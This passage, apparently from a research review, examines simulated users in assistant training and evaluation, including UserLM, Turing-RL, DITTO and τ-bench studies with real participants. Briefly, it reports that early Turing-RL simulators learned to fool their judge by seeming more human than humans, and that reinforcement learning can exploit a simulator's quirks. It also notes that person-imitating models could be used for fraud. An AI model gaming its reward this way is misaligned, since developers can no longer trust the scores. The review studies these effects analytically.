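The win rates have margins of error of just under 3 points. Suh and colleagues conclude that each step towards realism helps but that prompting doesn't close the gap. However, the evidence that personas help is weak. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with only real first messages 51% of the time, and 52% in a repeat with an even smaller assistant. Both results are within the margin of error. Real first messages made a clearer difference, and learning from real follow-ups made the largest. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with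 personas 58.5% of the time.

The fine-tuned simulator improved with size. Assistants trained with its 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions beat the untrained assistant 68%, 68% and 75% of the time, and the larger versions also predicted real users' messages more accurately. Suh and colleagues tried two newer models for role-playing, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and report no significant gain over the original. The larger of the two did beat the smaller 53.3% of the time, just outside the margin of error, so size may help a little. But even the 32-billion-parameter role-player produced an assistant that met fewer requirements (59.2%) than the one trained with the smallest fine-tuned simulator (60.7%). The role-players were already fluent, so the greater fluency of a more capable model didn't address their weakness.

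The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had its largest lead over the one trained with the basic role-player in creative writing, where it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. Its lead was 11.8 points in role-playing games and 10.2 in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on those tasks depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, which practice with users doesn't change.

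WildBench may miss a benefit, though. It supplies the conversation up to the last reply, so an assistant can't raise its score by drawing a missing requirement out of the user. A programmer who forgets to mention an edge case might well be better off with an assistant that has learned to ask.

### The user as the environment's transition function

Suh and colleagues explain the results with a term from reinforcement learning. An environment's transition function gives the probability of each possible next situation, given the current situation and the agent's action:

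$$P(\text{next situation} \mid \text{current situation},\ \text{action}).$$

In a chat, the user's replies determine what the assistant has to respond to next, much as a simulator's physics determines what happens after a simulated robot moves. Language models playing the user write much the same thing each time, whereas people are far less predictable. An assistant trained with these models therefore practises on only a small part of the range of conversations it will meet later.

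The problem grows with the length of the conversation. Suppose 70% of real users' follow-ups are of a kind that the role-player also sends. In a conversation with four follow-ups, the chance that all four are of a familiar kind is 0.7⁴, or 24%. A poor reply to one unfamiliar message can also lead to another unfamiliar message, because the user now has to correct the assistant.

Suh and colleagues compared two trained assistants turn by turn. When the fine-tuned simulator acted as the user, the assistant trained with a role-player fell further behind the other as conversations went on, but the gap stayed about the same when a role-player acted as the user.

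Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, trace such gaps to the way language models imitate people. A model playing a beginner in linear algebra understands any explanation at once, so training a tutor on it doesn't reward good explanations over bad ones. A simulated shopper accepts the first decent espresso machine because, unlike a real buyer, it won't have to clean it every week. Telling the shopper to be persistent makes it stubborn without giving it reasons to hold out. Lin and Tomlin also warn that reinforcement learning searches for such weaknesses, so if some odd phrasing makes the simulator cooperate, enough training will find it.

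The Berkeley experiment doesn't isolate predictability as the cause, because the fine-tuned simulator is both more varied and more accurate than the role-players, and either difference could explain its advantage. The personas are the closest test, since they add variety without adding data about people, and they helped little. This suggests that only the right kind of variety helps, although a handful of personas adds only a little variety.

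Only some kinds of accuracy in a simulator matter. Suh and colleagues compared the simulators' messages with real ones on nine measures. The simulators ranked in roughly the same order as the assistants they trained when scored on similarity in meaning, message length and when they stopped. This was not true of word length and capitalisation, so a developer who chose a simulator for its realistic capitalisation could easily choose the wrong one.

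### Swapping the simulators

Suh and colleagues propose training an assistant with one simulator and testing it with another, as a cheaper check than a human study. The table shows the average scores from the two training judges, rescaled to 0–100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with persona role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
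| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Persona role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Only comparisons within a row are fair, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others. The second fine-tuned simulator was trained on later conversations with newer versions of ChatGPT, and no assistant was trained with it.

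All three trained assistants look equally good when tested with the basic role-player, but the one trained with it falls about 10 points behind when tested with either fine-tuned simulator. Earlier studies often tested an assistant only with the simulator that had trained it, which could not have revealed this gap.

Testing the assistants with a different simulated user ranks them correctly but greatly overstates how much training improved them. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, practice with the basic role-player raised the score by 12 points, from 60.9 to 72.9, yet people had no preference between the assistants with and without this practice. Part of the gain may come from the assistant learning what the two judges score highly, which this test can't reveal because it changes the user but keeps the judges. On WildBench, which uses different judges, the gain in requirements met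 was only 2.5 points.

### Whether a simulator is needed at all

Someone who has enough real conversations to fine-tune a simulator could also train the assistant on them directly. Suh and colleagues tested this by having the assistant read a real conversation up to some point and write one reply, which the same judges scored. On WildBench, this assistant beat all three assistants trained with role-players. It won 49.3% of the time against the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, which is effectively a draw.

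The draw is partly due to the test, since WildBench also tests single replies to real conversations. In live conversations with five different simulated users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. But those scores again come from the training judges, and the human study did not include this assistant. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that direct training on the logs beats training with a role-player, but only weak evidence that a good simulator beats direct training.

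### How far the results reach

The assistants had 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the assistants most people use. A stronger assistant may already handle confusing users and have less to learn from them, or it may find a simulator's weaknesses faster. The experiment covers open-ended chat in English. A customer-service agent has to look things up and follow company rules, and Suh and colleagues say their fine-tuned simulator struggles with the long instructions such tasks require.

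Only one assistant of each size was trained with each simulator, so the margins of error account for chance in the choice of participants and test conversations, but not for variation between training runs. The smaller assistants' results on WildBench put the four simulators in the same order, which gives some reassurance that the order isn't due to luck in training.

A fine-tuned simulator can also become less reliable as training changes the assistant. The simulator learned how people respond to older versions of ChatGPT, so it has to extrapolate more as the assistant's replies become less like ChatGPT's. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and continuing for only a few turns, so that errors have fewer turns to accumulate. An assistant trained that way would have less chance to learn behavior that helps only later in a conversation.

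The reward also still came from model judges, with the biases that such judges have when they label preferences.

### UserLM: predicting the user's next message

The fine-tuned simulator follows a recipe from *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026), which trains a model called UserLM to write the user's side of a conversation. Given the user's goal and the conversation so far, UserLM predicts the user's next message, or a special marker that ends the conversation after the last reply. Training increases the probability it gives to the words the user actually wrote. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, learned from about 344,000 WildChat conversations.

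Without a goal, nobody can direct the user simulator to a particular task, but if the goal contains everything the user said, the simulator just copies it. Naous and colleagues settled on a short summary that leaves out the specifics.

In one of several tests of the simulators, the simulated user asks a quiz question with a list of possible answers, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A real user wouldn't know, but GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer in 61% of cases, compared with 20% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 6% for UserLM. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation at the right time. Its strength as an assistant made it a worse simulated user here, because a realistic user is less helpful than an assistant.

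The main result is that GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 74.6% on 65 mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. It may be, but no people attempted the tasks, and a poor simulator can also lower the score. UserLM passed on about 76% of the information in each task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and invented extra demands much more often, such as a particular function name. Microsoft, which released UserLM, warns on the model's information page that these inventions can conflict with the task. It also recommends filters to stop UserLM from repeating itself or ending conversations.

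### Turing-RL: passing for a particular person

Predicting the exact words has a drawback, since the same person could have written many other things. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator for any reply that could pass as the person's own. A judge model reads the person's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible replies, one real and one generated. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the generated one does. The reward is

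$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

A score of 4, which means the judge can't tell, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because early versions learned to seem more human to the judge than the humans did.

They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on real replies, then trained it with this reward. For comparison, they trained another copy to match the real reply's content. In the final test, 360 people tried to pick the real reply from each pair. The table shows how often participants picked the generated one, with margins of error of 5 or 6 points.

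| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning, then matching content | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

On Reddit, Turing-RL did better than fine-tuning but no better than matching content. In chatbot conversations it did better than both, and people took the simulator for the real person 57% of the time. They chose the real person less often, so the cap did not entirely prevent the overshoot.

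A simulator can also pass this test one reply at a time without showing a realistic range of behaviour. One that always gave the safest plausible reply could fool every judge and still be as predictable as a role-player. In one of the paper's examples, the real user suddenly changes the subject, while every model stays on topic. Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant with their simulator, so it is unclear whether the better simulator would produce a better assistant. They do point out that a model that can pass as a specific person has a more immediate use in fraud.

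### DITTO: learning from written criticism

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DITTO, which learns from written criticism as well as scores, because a score alone doesn't show a simulator what to change. The model produces a draft, and a judge returns a score and a critique. The same model then tries again using the critique, and the judge scores the second attempt. GRPO compares drafts and second attempts in one group, so if the second attempts score higher, training makes that kind of behaviour more likely. A further update trains the model to make better use of criticism, although it works without criticism once training is over.

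Sun and colleagues trained and tested an 8-billion-parameter model on ten tasks, including playing a chatbot user, imitating a literary character and predicting which wrong answer a confused pupil would choose. The average score rose 36%, from 0.533 to 0.726, and DITTO beat GPT-5.4 on six of the ten tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with scores but no critiques, reached 0.678, so about three quarters of the improvement came from practising the tasks and a quarter from the critiques.

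On a set of tests taken from the UserLM paper, DITTO scored 0.930 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.575. Unlike GPT-5.4, DITTO was trained on exercises built from the same sources as those tests. For most tasks, the model that wrote the critiques also judged the final evaluation, so DITTO may have learned to produce output that this particular model scores highly.

Some of the ten tasks also reward skill more than behaving like a person. In a haggling exercise, the critique is that the model failed to find a deal the buyer would accept. Correcting this makes the model a better negotiator but not necessarily a more realistic one, because many real sellers would also have lost the sale.

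### Letting the simulated user do the grading

UserLM, Turing-RL and DITTO all improve what the simulated user writes. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, also try to replace the separate judges. Before each message, their simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply and rates the reply from 1 to 5, and those ratings become the reward. Assistants trained this way did about as well as assistants trained with separate judges, using less than half the compute.

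Private ratings are useful because users seldom say what they think. In the WildChat data, only 14% of follow-up messages contained a complaint or correction, and 1% contained praise. But WildChat doesn't record what users thought, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer a rating from each conversation and trained the simulator on those guesses. The reward therefore still depends, indirectly, on a model's judgement. *MIMESIS* uses scarcer data for its simulator's private reasoning: 2,155 conversations in which users themselves explained why they wrote each message and how they understood the assistant's reply.

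## Replacing the simulated customer with 451 real people

Suh and colleagues asked people to judge assistants that had finished training. Another way to check a simulated user is to give a real person the same task with the same assistant and compare the results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer.

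### How τ-bench scores an agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks set in a fictional online shop and 50 in a fictional airline. The agent has a policy document and software tools for reading and changing the company's database. The simulated customer follows a written instruction that the agent can't see.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money and asks to know both amounts. In the instruction, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief". To succeed, the agent has to process the bottle's return and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

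A program then calculates the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Otherwise each is 0. An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only one of the two figures scores 1 × 0 = 0.

This rule works only if each task has a single right outcome, so Yao and colleagues kept revising the instructions until trial runs revealed no ambiguity. The instructions therefore specify details, such as how the customer wants to pay, that a real customer might not have thought about. Yao and colleagues also note that a reward of 1 doesn't guarantee good service. An agent could still earn it after processing the return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy.

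Newer tests have kept the basic design. *T1-Bench* (2026) runs without any people, and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional behaviour to the simulated customer.

### Measuring how closely a simulator matches people

Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recruited 451 adults in the United States through an online platform. Participants read a task instruction, played the customer in a chat with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey about the service. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

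The comparison covers four dimensions of behaviour:

- Communication style includes the length of messages, how much that length varies, and how often the customer is polite.
- Information pattern is how much the customer reveals and how early, for example the number of order numbers and email addresses in each message.
- Clarification covers questions, pushback, and expressions of doubt or certainty.
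- Error reaction covers emotion, accusations and changes of approach.

A program counts these features using word lists and text patterns. If a feature has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its politeness score is 100 × (2 × 15.3)/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Each dimension's score is the average of its features' scores.

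Because the formula depends on the ratio between the two values, a rare behaviour can affect the score as much as a common one. On a subset of 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini in none, which gives a score of zero. If GPT-5-mini had asked in 1% of its messages, it would have scored 89.

The calibration error measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. It sorts the tasks into five groups by difficulty and averages the gaps:

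$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert s_b - h_b\rvert,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks, and $s_b$ and $h_b$ are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Suppose there were only two groups of equal size. The agent succeeds with the simulator on 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, and with people on 80% and 60%. The overall rates, 65% and 70%, are close, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15, because errors in opposite directions do not cancel out.

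A language model rates the same conversations as the participants, using the same survey. The rating error is the average difference between the two sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The User-Sim Index averages the four behaviour scores and the two errors, with each error $e$ converted to $100 \times (1-e)$. The figures are for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index of the 31 simulators. The column for people shows how closely the groups of participants matched one another.

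| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Calibration, from errors of 0.119 and 0.081 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1's six scores add up to 456.2, and a sixth of that is 76.0.

The 97.4 for people's ratings looks too high. It would mean that two participants who had separate conversations about the same task differed on average by less than 3% of the scale, although most questions had only three to five possible answers. Zhou and colleagues may have compared group averages for this figure. Even if it were only 78.3, the best simulator's score, people's index would still be 89.5.

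### An easier customer

Communication style was the weakest area for DeepSeek-V3.1 and most of the other simulators. Of the messages people wrote, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a participant returning an air purifier identified himself with just a name and postcode and took eight messages to finish. GPT-4o gave its details unprompted, in polite, complete sentences, and finished in three messages.

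Simulators erred in different directions on clarification. GPT-4o expressed doubt in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people, while UserLM, the simulator trained on real chatbot users' messages, did so in only 3.0%. UserLM also stressed its certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people. Simulators protested less when something went wrong. After the agent looked up the wrong booking, a participant repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one. This example is clearer than the error-reaction scores, which are based on emotional and accusing words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has made a mistake.

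Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode" for the agent. By τ-bench's rule, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulated customer is more realistic, however. The agent succeeded less than 63.6% of the time with the four models that other researchers had trained to simulate users or write like humans, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions. UserLM, for example, sometimes began a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

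The ratings were also inflated. GPT-5.1, whose rating error was close to average, rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than participants did on a three-point scale, or 55% of the distance from "no" to "yes". Its overall rating was too high by 18% of the scale. It also overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again, but slightly underestimated how often the agent had completed the task.

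More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more faithfully. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an index of 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had 61.7. Claude Opus 4, at 59.2, did worse than Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that scored 69.5. Among OpenAI's models, though, the more capable ones did tend to match people better. The rankings do not depend entirely on the agent, since the order changed little when Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with five simulators and a different agent.

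They also tried to fix the problem with a better prompt, which instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and emotional messages became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In this test, telling the model about the differences was not enough to make it behave like the average person, though a different prompt might still work, since they tried only one on 50 tasks.

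### The reward rule and the customer's opinion

In the 495 conversations with people, participants judged 70.6% of those with a τ-bench reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. If both figures use the same definition of success, participants judged conversations successful about as often when the agent failed τ-bench's rule as when it passed.

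Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match, was 0.168 between the reward and the participants' verdicts. The reward was no better as a guide to the quality of the service. Conversations with rewards of 0 and 1 had nearly the same distribution of answers to all eight survey questions, which covered:

- whether the agent completed the task;
- how efficient it was;
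- whether it asked too many or too few questions;
- how much effort those questions took to answer;
- how human it seemed;
- how smoothly the conversation went;
- its overall performance;
- whether the participant would use it again.

Correct refusals may explain some of the conversations that received a reward of 1 but that participants did not count as successes. Suppose a customer asks to change a ticket that can't be changed under the airline's policy. If the agent refuses and explains why, the database correctly stays unchanged and the reward is 1, but the customer leaves without the change. The survey had a separate answer for this situation, and 81% of the conversations in which participants chose it had a reward of 1.

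The rule can also fail an agent that solved the problem in an acceptable way the rule's designers hadn't expected, and later audits found some faulty tasks in τ-bench. But participants could be wrong too, because they had only the instruction and no list of correct outcomes. If the agent exchanged a lamp for one with the wrong power source, a participant who hadn't checked the details might have called the task a success. The rule therefore wasn't necessarily wrong in 70.6% of those cases.

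The survey answers about effort and smoothness are harder to dismiss, because the participants were reporting their own experience. An agent trained only on this reward would learn to leave the database in the right state, but it would not be rewarded for asking fewer questions or explaining a refusal kindly.

### Customers in four countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) also replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people and asked whether the simulation fits some groups better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person completed four of 18 shop tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o.

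They first checked how much the choice of simulator matters, using all 115 shop tasks and no people. The same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages three runs. For the two Claude models, the runs varied by three or four points, so chance may explain some of the nearly nine-point difference between them. Still, a developer who changed simulators between two versions of an agent could easily mistake the simulator's effect for an improvement in the agent.

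#### Hard tasks that people found easier

Seshadri and colleagues chose the 18 tasks by running the test five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then taking three tasks from each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five. This selection fixed the simulator's average success rate at 50%, and participants in the United States came close to it, at 45.2%. The calibration error was much larger than that gap, at 15.1 percentage points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer never did, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time.

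Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers selected them. If the agent's true success rate with the simulator on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, and the task then counts as having a 0% success rate. Five more runs with the same simulator would probably include a success, just as trials with people did. Zhou and colleagues had less of this problem because they based difficulty on the average over all their simulators. Selection doesn't explain the gap at the 60% level as easily, though with three tasks per level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

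Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures of each kind. The agent was to blame for 49% of the simulated failures and the customer for 40%. With people, the agent was to blame for 24% and the customer for 62%, often because of a misunderstanding or an incomplete answer. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and might overlook the need to help customers avoid making their own.

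#### A worse fit for some dialects

| Group | Success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
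| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap in success between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

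Each group's calibration error is based on the same simulated results, so a group with which the agent succeeds less often will tend to have a larger error, whatever its members write. All the Standard American English speakers in the study were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the comparison can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Their messages were about equally long and polite, so the simplest measures of style don't explain the gap either. Whatever the cause, a developer would see a simulated success rate that was close to the average for one group and about 11 points too high for the other.

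Changing the simulator's prompt reduced calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, the error fell by 6.2 points for Indian participants and 4.9 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a local first name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

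### Tutoring and writing with user profiles

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on a mathematics problem or a document such as an email or a blog post. Participants chose a problem or topic that interested them and rated the assistant from 1 to 10 afterwards.

GPT-4o then played the user in the same tasks, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants. In some versions, the simulator received a profile of the person it was replacing. A full profile covered the person's knowledge or preferences, writing style and conversational habits, such as how often they asked for clarification.

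Dou and colleagues sorted the conversations into 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type, and compared how people and simulators ranked them. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For simulators without a profile, the correlation was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. With the best profiles, it rose to 0.77 and 0.70. The simulated conversations cost less than 3% as much as the human ones.

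Averaging over about 16 conversations per group removes much of the variation between people. For single conversations, the correlation with the same profiles was only 0.36 for mathematics and 0.33 for documents, partly because people disagree with one another. When two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than a point 42% of the time.

For mathematics, the simulator ranked the nine assistants, as a developer would want to do, in nearly the same order as people did. The rank correlation was 0.88 with the best profile and 0.97 without a profile. For documents it was only 0.37. People gave seven of the assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, and the two weaker ones 5.92 and 7.45. The correlation between ratings, rather than ranks, was 0.93, so the simulator could identify the weak assistants but couldn't put the good ones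 in the same order as people did. The good assistants' ratings were so close that another group of people might not have reproduced that order either.

The profiles also contained more information than a developer would normally have. GPT-4o wrote each one from the conversation that the simulator was then meant to replace. A profile recording that someone struggled with a concept may partly reflect how badly the assistant explained it. Dou and colleagues' results show that a simulator can make good use of an accurate profile, but they don't show how a developer would get one for a new user.

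### Shopping with a good and a bad assistant

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) applied three tests to simulated shoppers. For its data, 897 paid participants at Google had 4,146 conversations about clothes and shoes, with instructions to shop as if for themselves. Without knowing it, participants got a helpful assistant in about 80% of the conversations and, in the rest, a deliberately bad one that misread keywords, asked irrelevant questions and offered fun facts.

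All three simulated shoppers were based on Google's Gemini models. Meshi and colleagues gave the first only a prompt. They gave the second a prompt and also, before each message, the three most similar real conversations. They fine-tuned the third on the participants' messages.

#### Comparing populations

The first test compares the distribution of each behaviour among simulated and real shoppers. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 60% of people finish within three turns but only 10% of simulated shoppers do, the statistic is at least 0.5. These are results with the helpful assistant:

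| | Prompt only | With real examples | Fine-tuned | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Words in the user's messages | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The simulators that used real conversations were closer to people on most of the 11 behaviours, but two random samples of people were much closer to each other. Like the User-Sim Index, this test compares populations, not individuals.

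#### Telling simulated shoppers from real ones

Meshi and colleagues also trained a discriminator, a language model that estimates the probability that a human wrote the user's side of a conversation. It classified 99% of new conversations correctly and gave simulated ones an average probability of 0.004. The fine-tuned simulator did no better than the others.

A score near zero shows that simulated conversations differ from human ones, but not how much the difference would affect an assistant. A program that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time, so the simulators had a recognisable vocabulary. That may not matter much to an assistant that only needs to find the right shoes. The discriminator also learns the quirks of the simulators it has seen. One trained only on the prompted simulator's conversations mistook 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations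 for human.

#### An unfamiliar assistant

A developer wants to know how people will react to an assistant that does not exist yet. To imitate that situation, Meshi and colleagues gave two simulators data only from conversations with the helpful assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. They could compare the simulators' reactions with those of the participants who had talked to the bad assistant.

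Both simulators became more frustrated, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The fine-tuned simulator's rate of accepting recommendations was statistically indistinguishable from people's. By contrast, the simulator given only a prompt stayed "unnaturally polite and patient", according to Google's summary of *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026).

This is the most encouraging result for simulated users in these studies, because a simulator could not have passed just by copying old conversations. However, it covers only one kind of bad assistant, and the simulators' conversations still differed in length from people's. A language model assigned the frustration scores by reading the conversations, and its scores for individual turns correlated at only 0.17 with what participants reported feeling.

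Human readers did no better, with a correlation of 0.12, and they agreed with the model far more than either agreed with the participants. This may be because users leave things unsaid, which could also explain some of the rating error in Zhou and colleagues' study, where the models judged other people's conversations.

### Why the verdicts differ

An error that raises every agent's success rate equally does not change their ranking, but it overstates how well each agent will do with people. If simulated customers add 14 points, an agent that succeeds 78% of the time with them will succeed 64% of the time with people. Dou and colleagues tested rankings, using assistants of very different quality. Zhou and colleagues tested success rates with one agent, as did Seshadri and colleagues, so neither study shows whether the simulators would have ranked several agents correctly.

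The simulators in the more favourable studies also had more information about the people they replaced. Dou and colleagues' best simulators had a profile of each user, and Meshi and colleagues' had real conversations from the same group of shoppers. In τ-bench, the simulator normally has only the task instruction, and Zhou and colleagues' improved prompt described how people behave in general.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. This would cost much less than using people throughout, but it would need enough conversations to detect small differences between agents.

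The people in the τ-bench studies were also acting. They had not bought the water bottle or missed the flight, and one of Seshadri and colleagues' tasks asked them to imagine that they had won a lottery. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the part well enough, which may have removed some of the confused or careless behaviour that real customers show. Dou and colleagues' participants at least chose their own topics, and Meshi and colleagues' participants followed their own taste in shoes, although they did not have to pay for them.

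A simulator with a perfect User-Sim Index would therefore match paid participants following a script. Someone with their own money at stake might argue longer or check the agent's work more carefully, so the 63.6% success rate with participants is only an estimate of how the agent would do with real customers.

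## Simulated investors compared with 80 real ones

A simulated customer may need only a task and a way of talking, but a simulated investor also needs an attitude to risk. Drawdown limits and volatility penalties set that attitude by formula. A language model playing an investor shows an attitude to risk even when nobody specifies one, and that attitude may have little to do with the person the model is meant to represent.

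### Risk attitudes by default and on request

Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three models a questionnaire that the broker Charles Schwab offers to investors. Two of its seven questions ask how long the money will stay invested. The other five produce a risk score, for example by asking whether the investor would sell or buy more after a loss. Each model answered the questionnaire 100 times as "an individual investor", then 100 times each as a risk-averse, a risk-neutral and a risk-seeking person. These are the average risk scores:

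| Role in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |

All three models followed the instruction, which was easy because one question asks whether the person takes more or less risk than average, and the prompt had already given the answer. The instruction's effect on time horizons differed by model. GPT-4o gave risk-seeking investors a longer horizon than risk-averse ones, Gemini gave them a much shorter one, and Llama gave both groups similar horizons.

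Describing the investor's wealth had almost as much effect as stating their attitude. Gemini's score rose from 8 for an investor with below-average wealth to 31 for one with above-average wealth. Cho and colleagues did not give the questionnaire to people, so their results don't show how large this difference should be. Some people with little money invest boldly and some rich people are cautious, but a population simulated from such descriptions would contain few of either.

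Those models date from 2024, and newer ones behave differently. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offered the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The leading reasoning models chose much like an agent that always takes the higher average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The other leading models were less consistent, but their choices were not much closer to people's. The highest correlation between any leading model's choices and people's was 0.42. Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the higher average payoff, so the gap between models and people would probably be smaller on ordinary gambles.

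*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) gave newer models a choice between various sure amounts and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the gamble at almost exactly its average of 10 tokens, regardless of who would receive the tokens. Claude Opus 5 valued it at 9.1 when choosing for itself and 8.0 when choosing for a person, and Kimi K3 at 9.6 and 7.8. When the payoffs were in dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol also became more cautious as the stakes rose. At an average payoff of $10 million, it would accept a sure amount about 8% below that average to avoid the gamble.

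Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff and base their choices on it. A developer who wants such a model to simulate a nervous investor therefore has to describe that investor to it.

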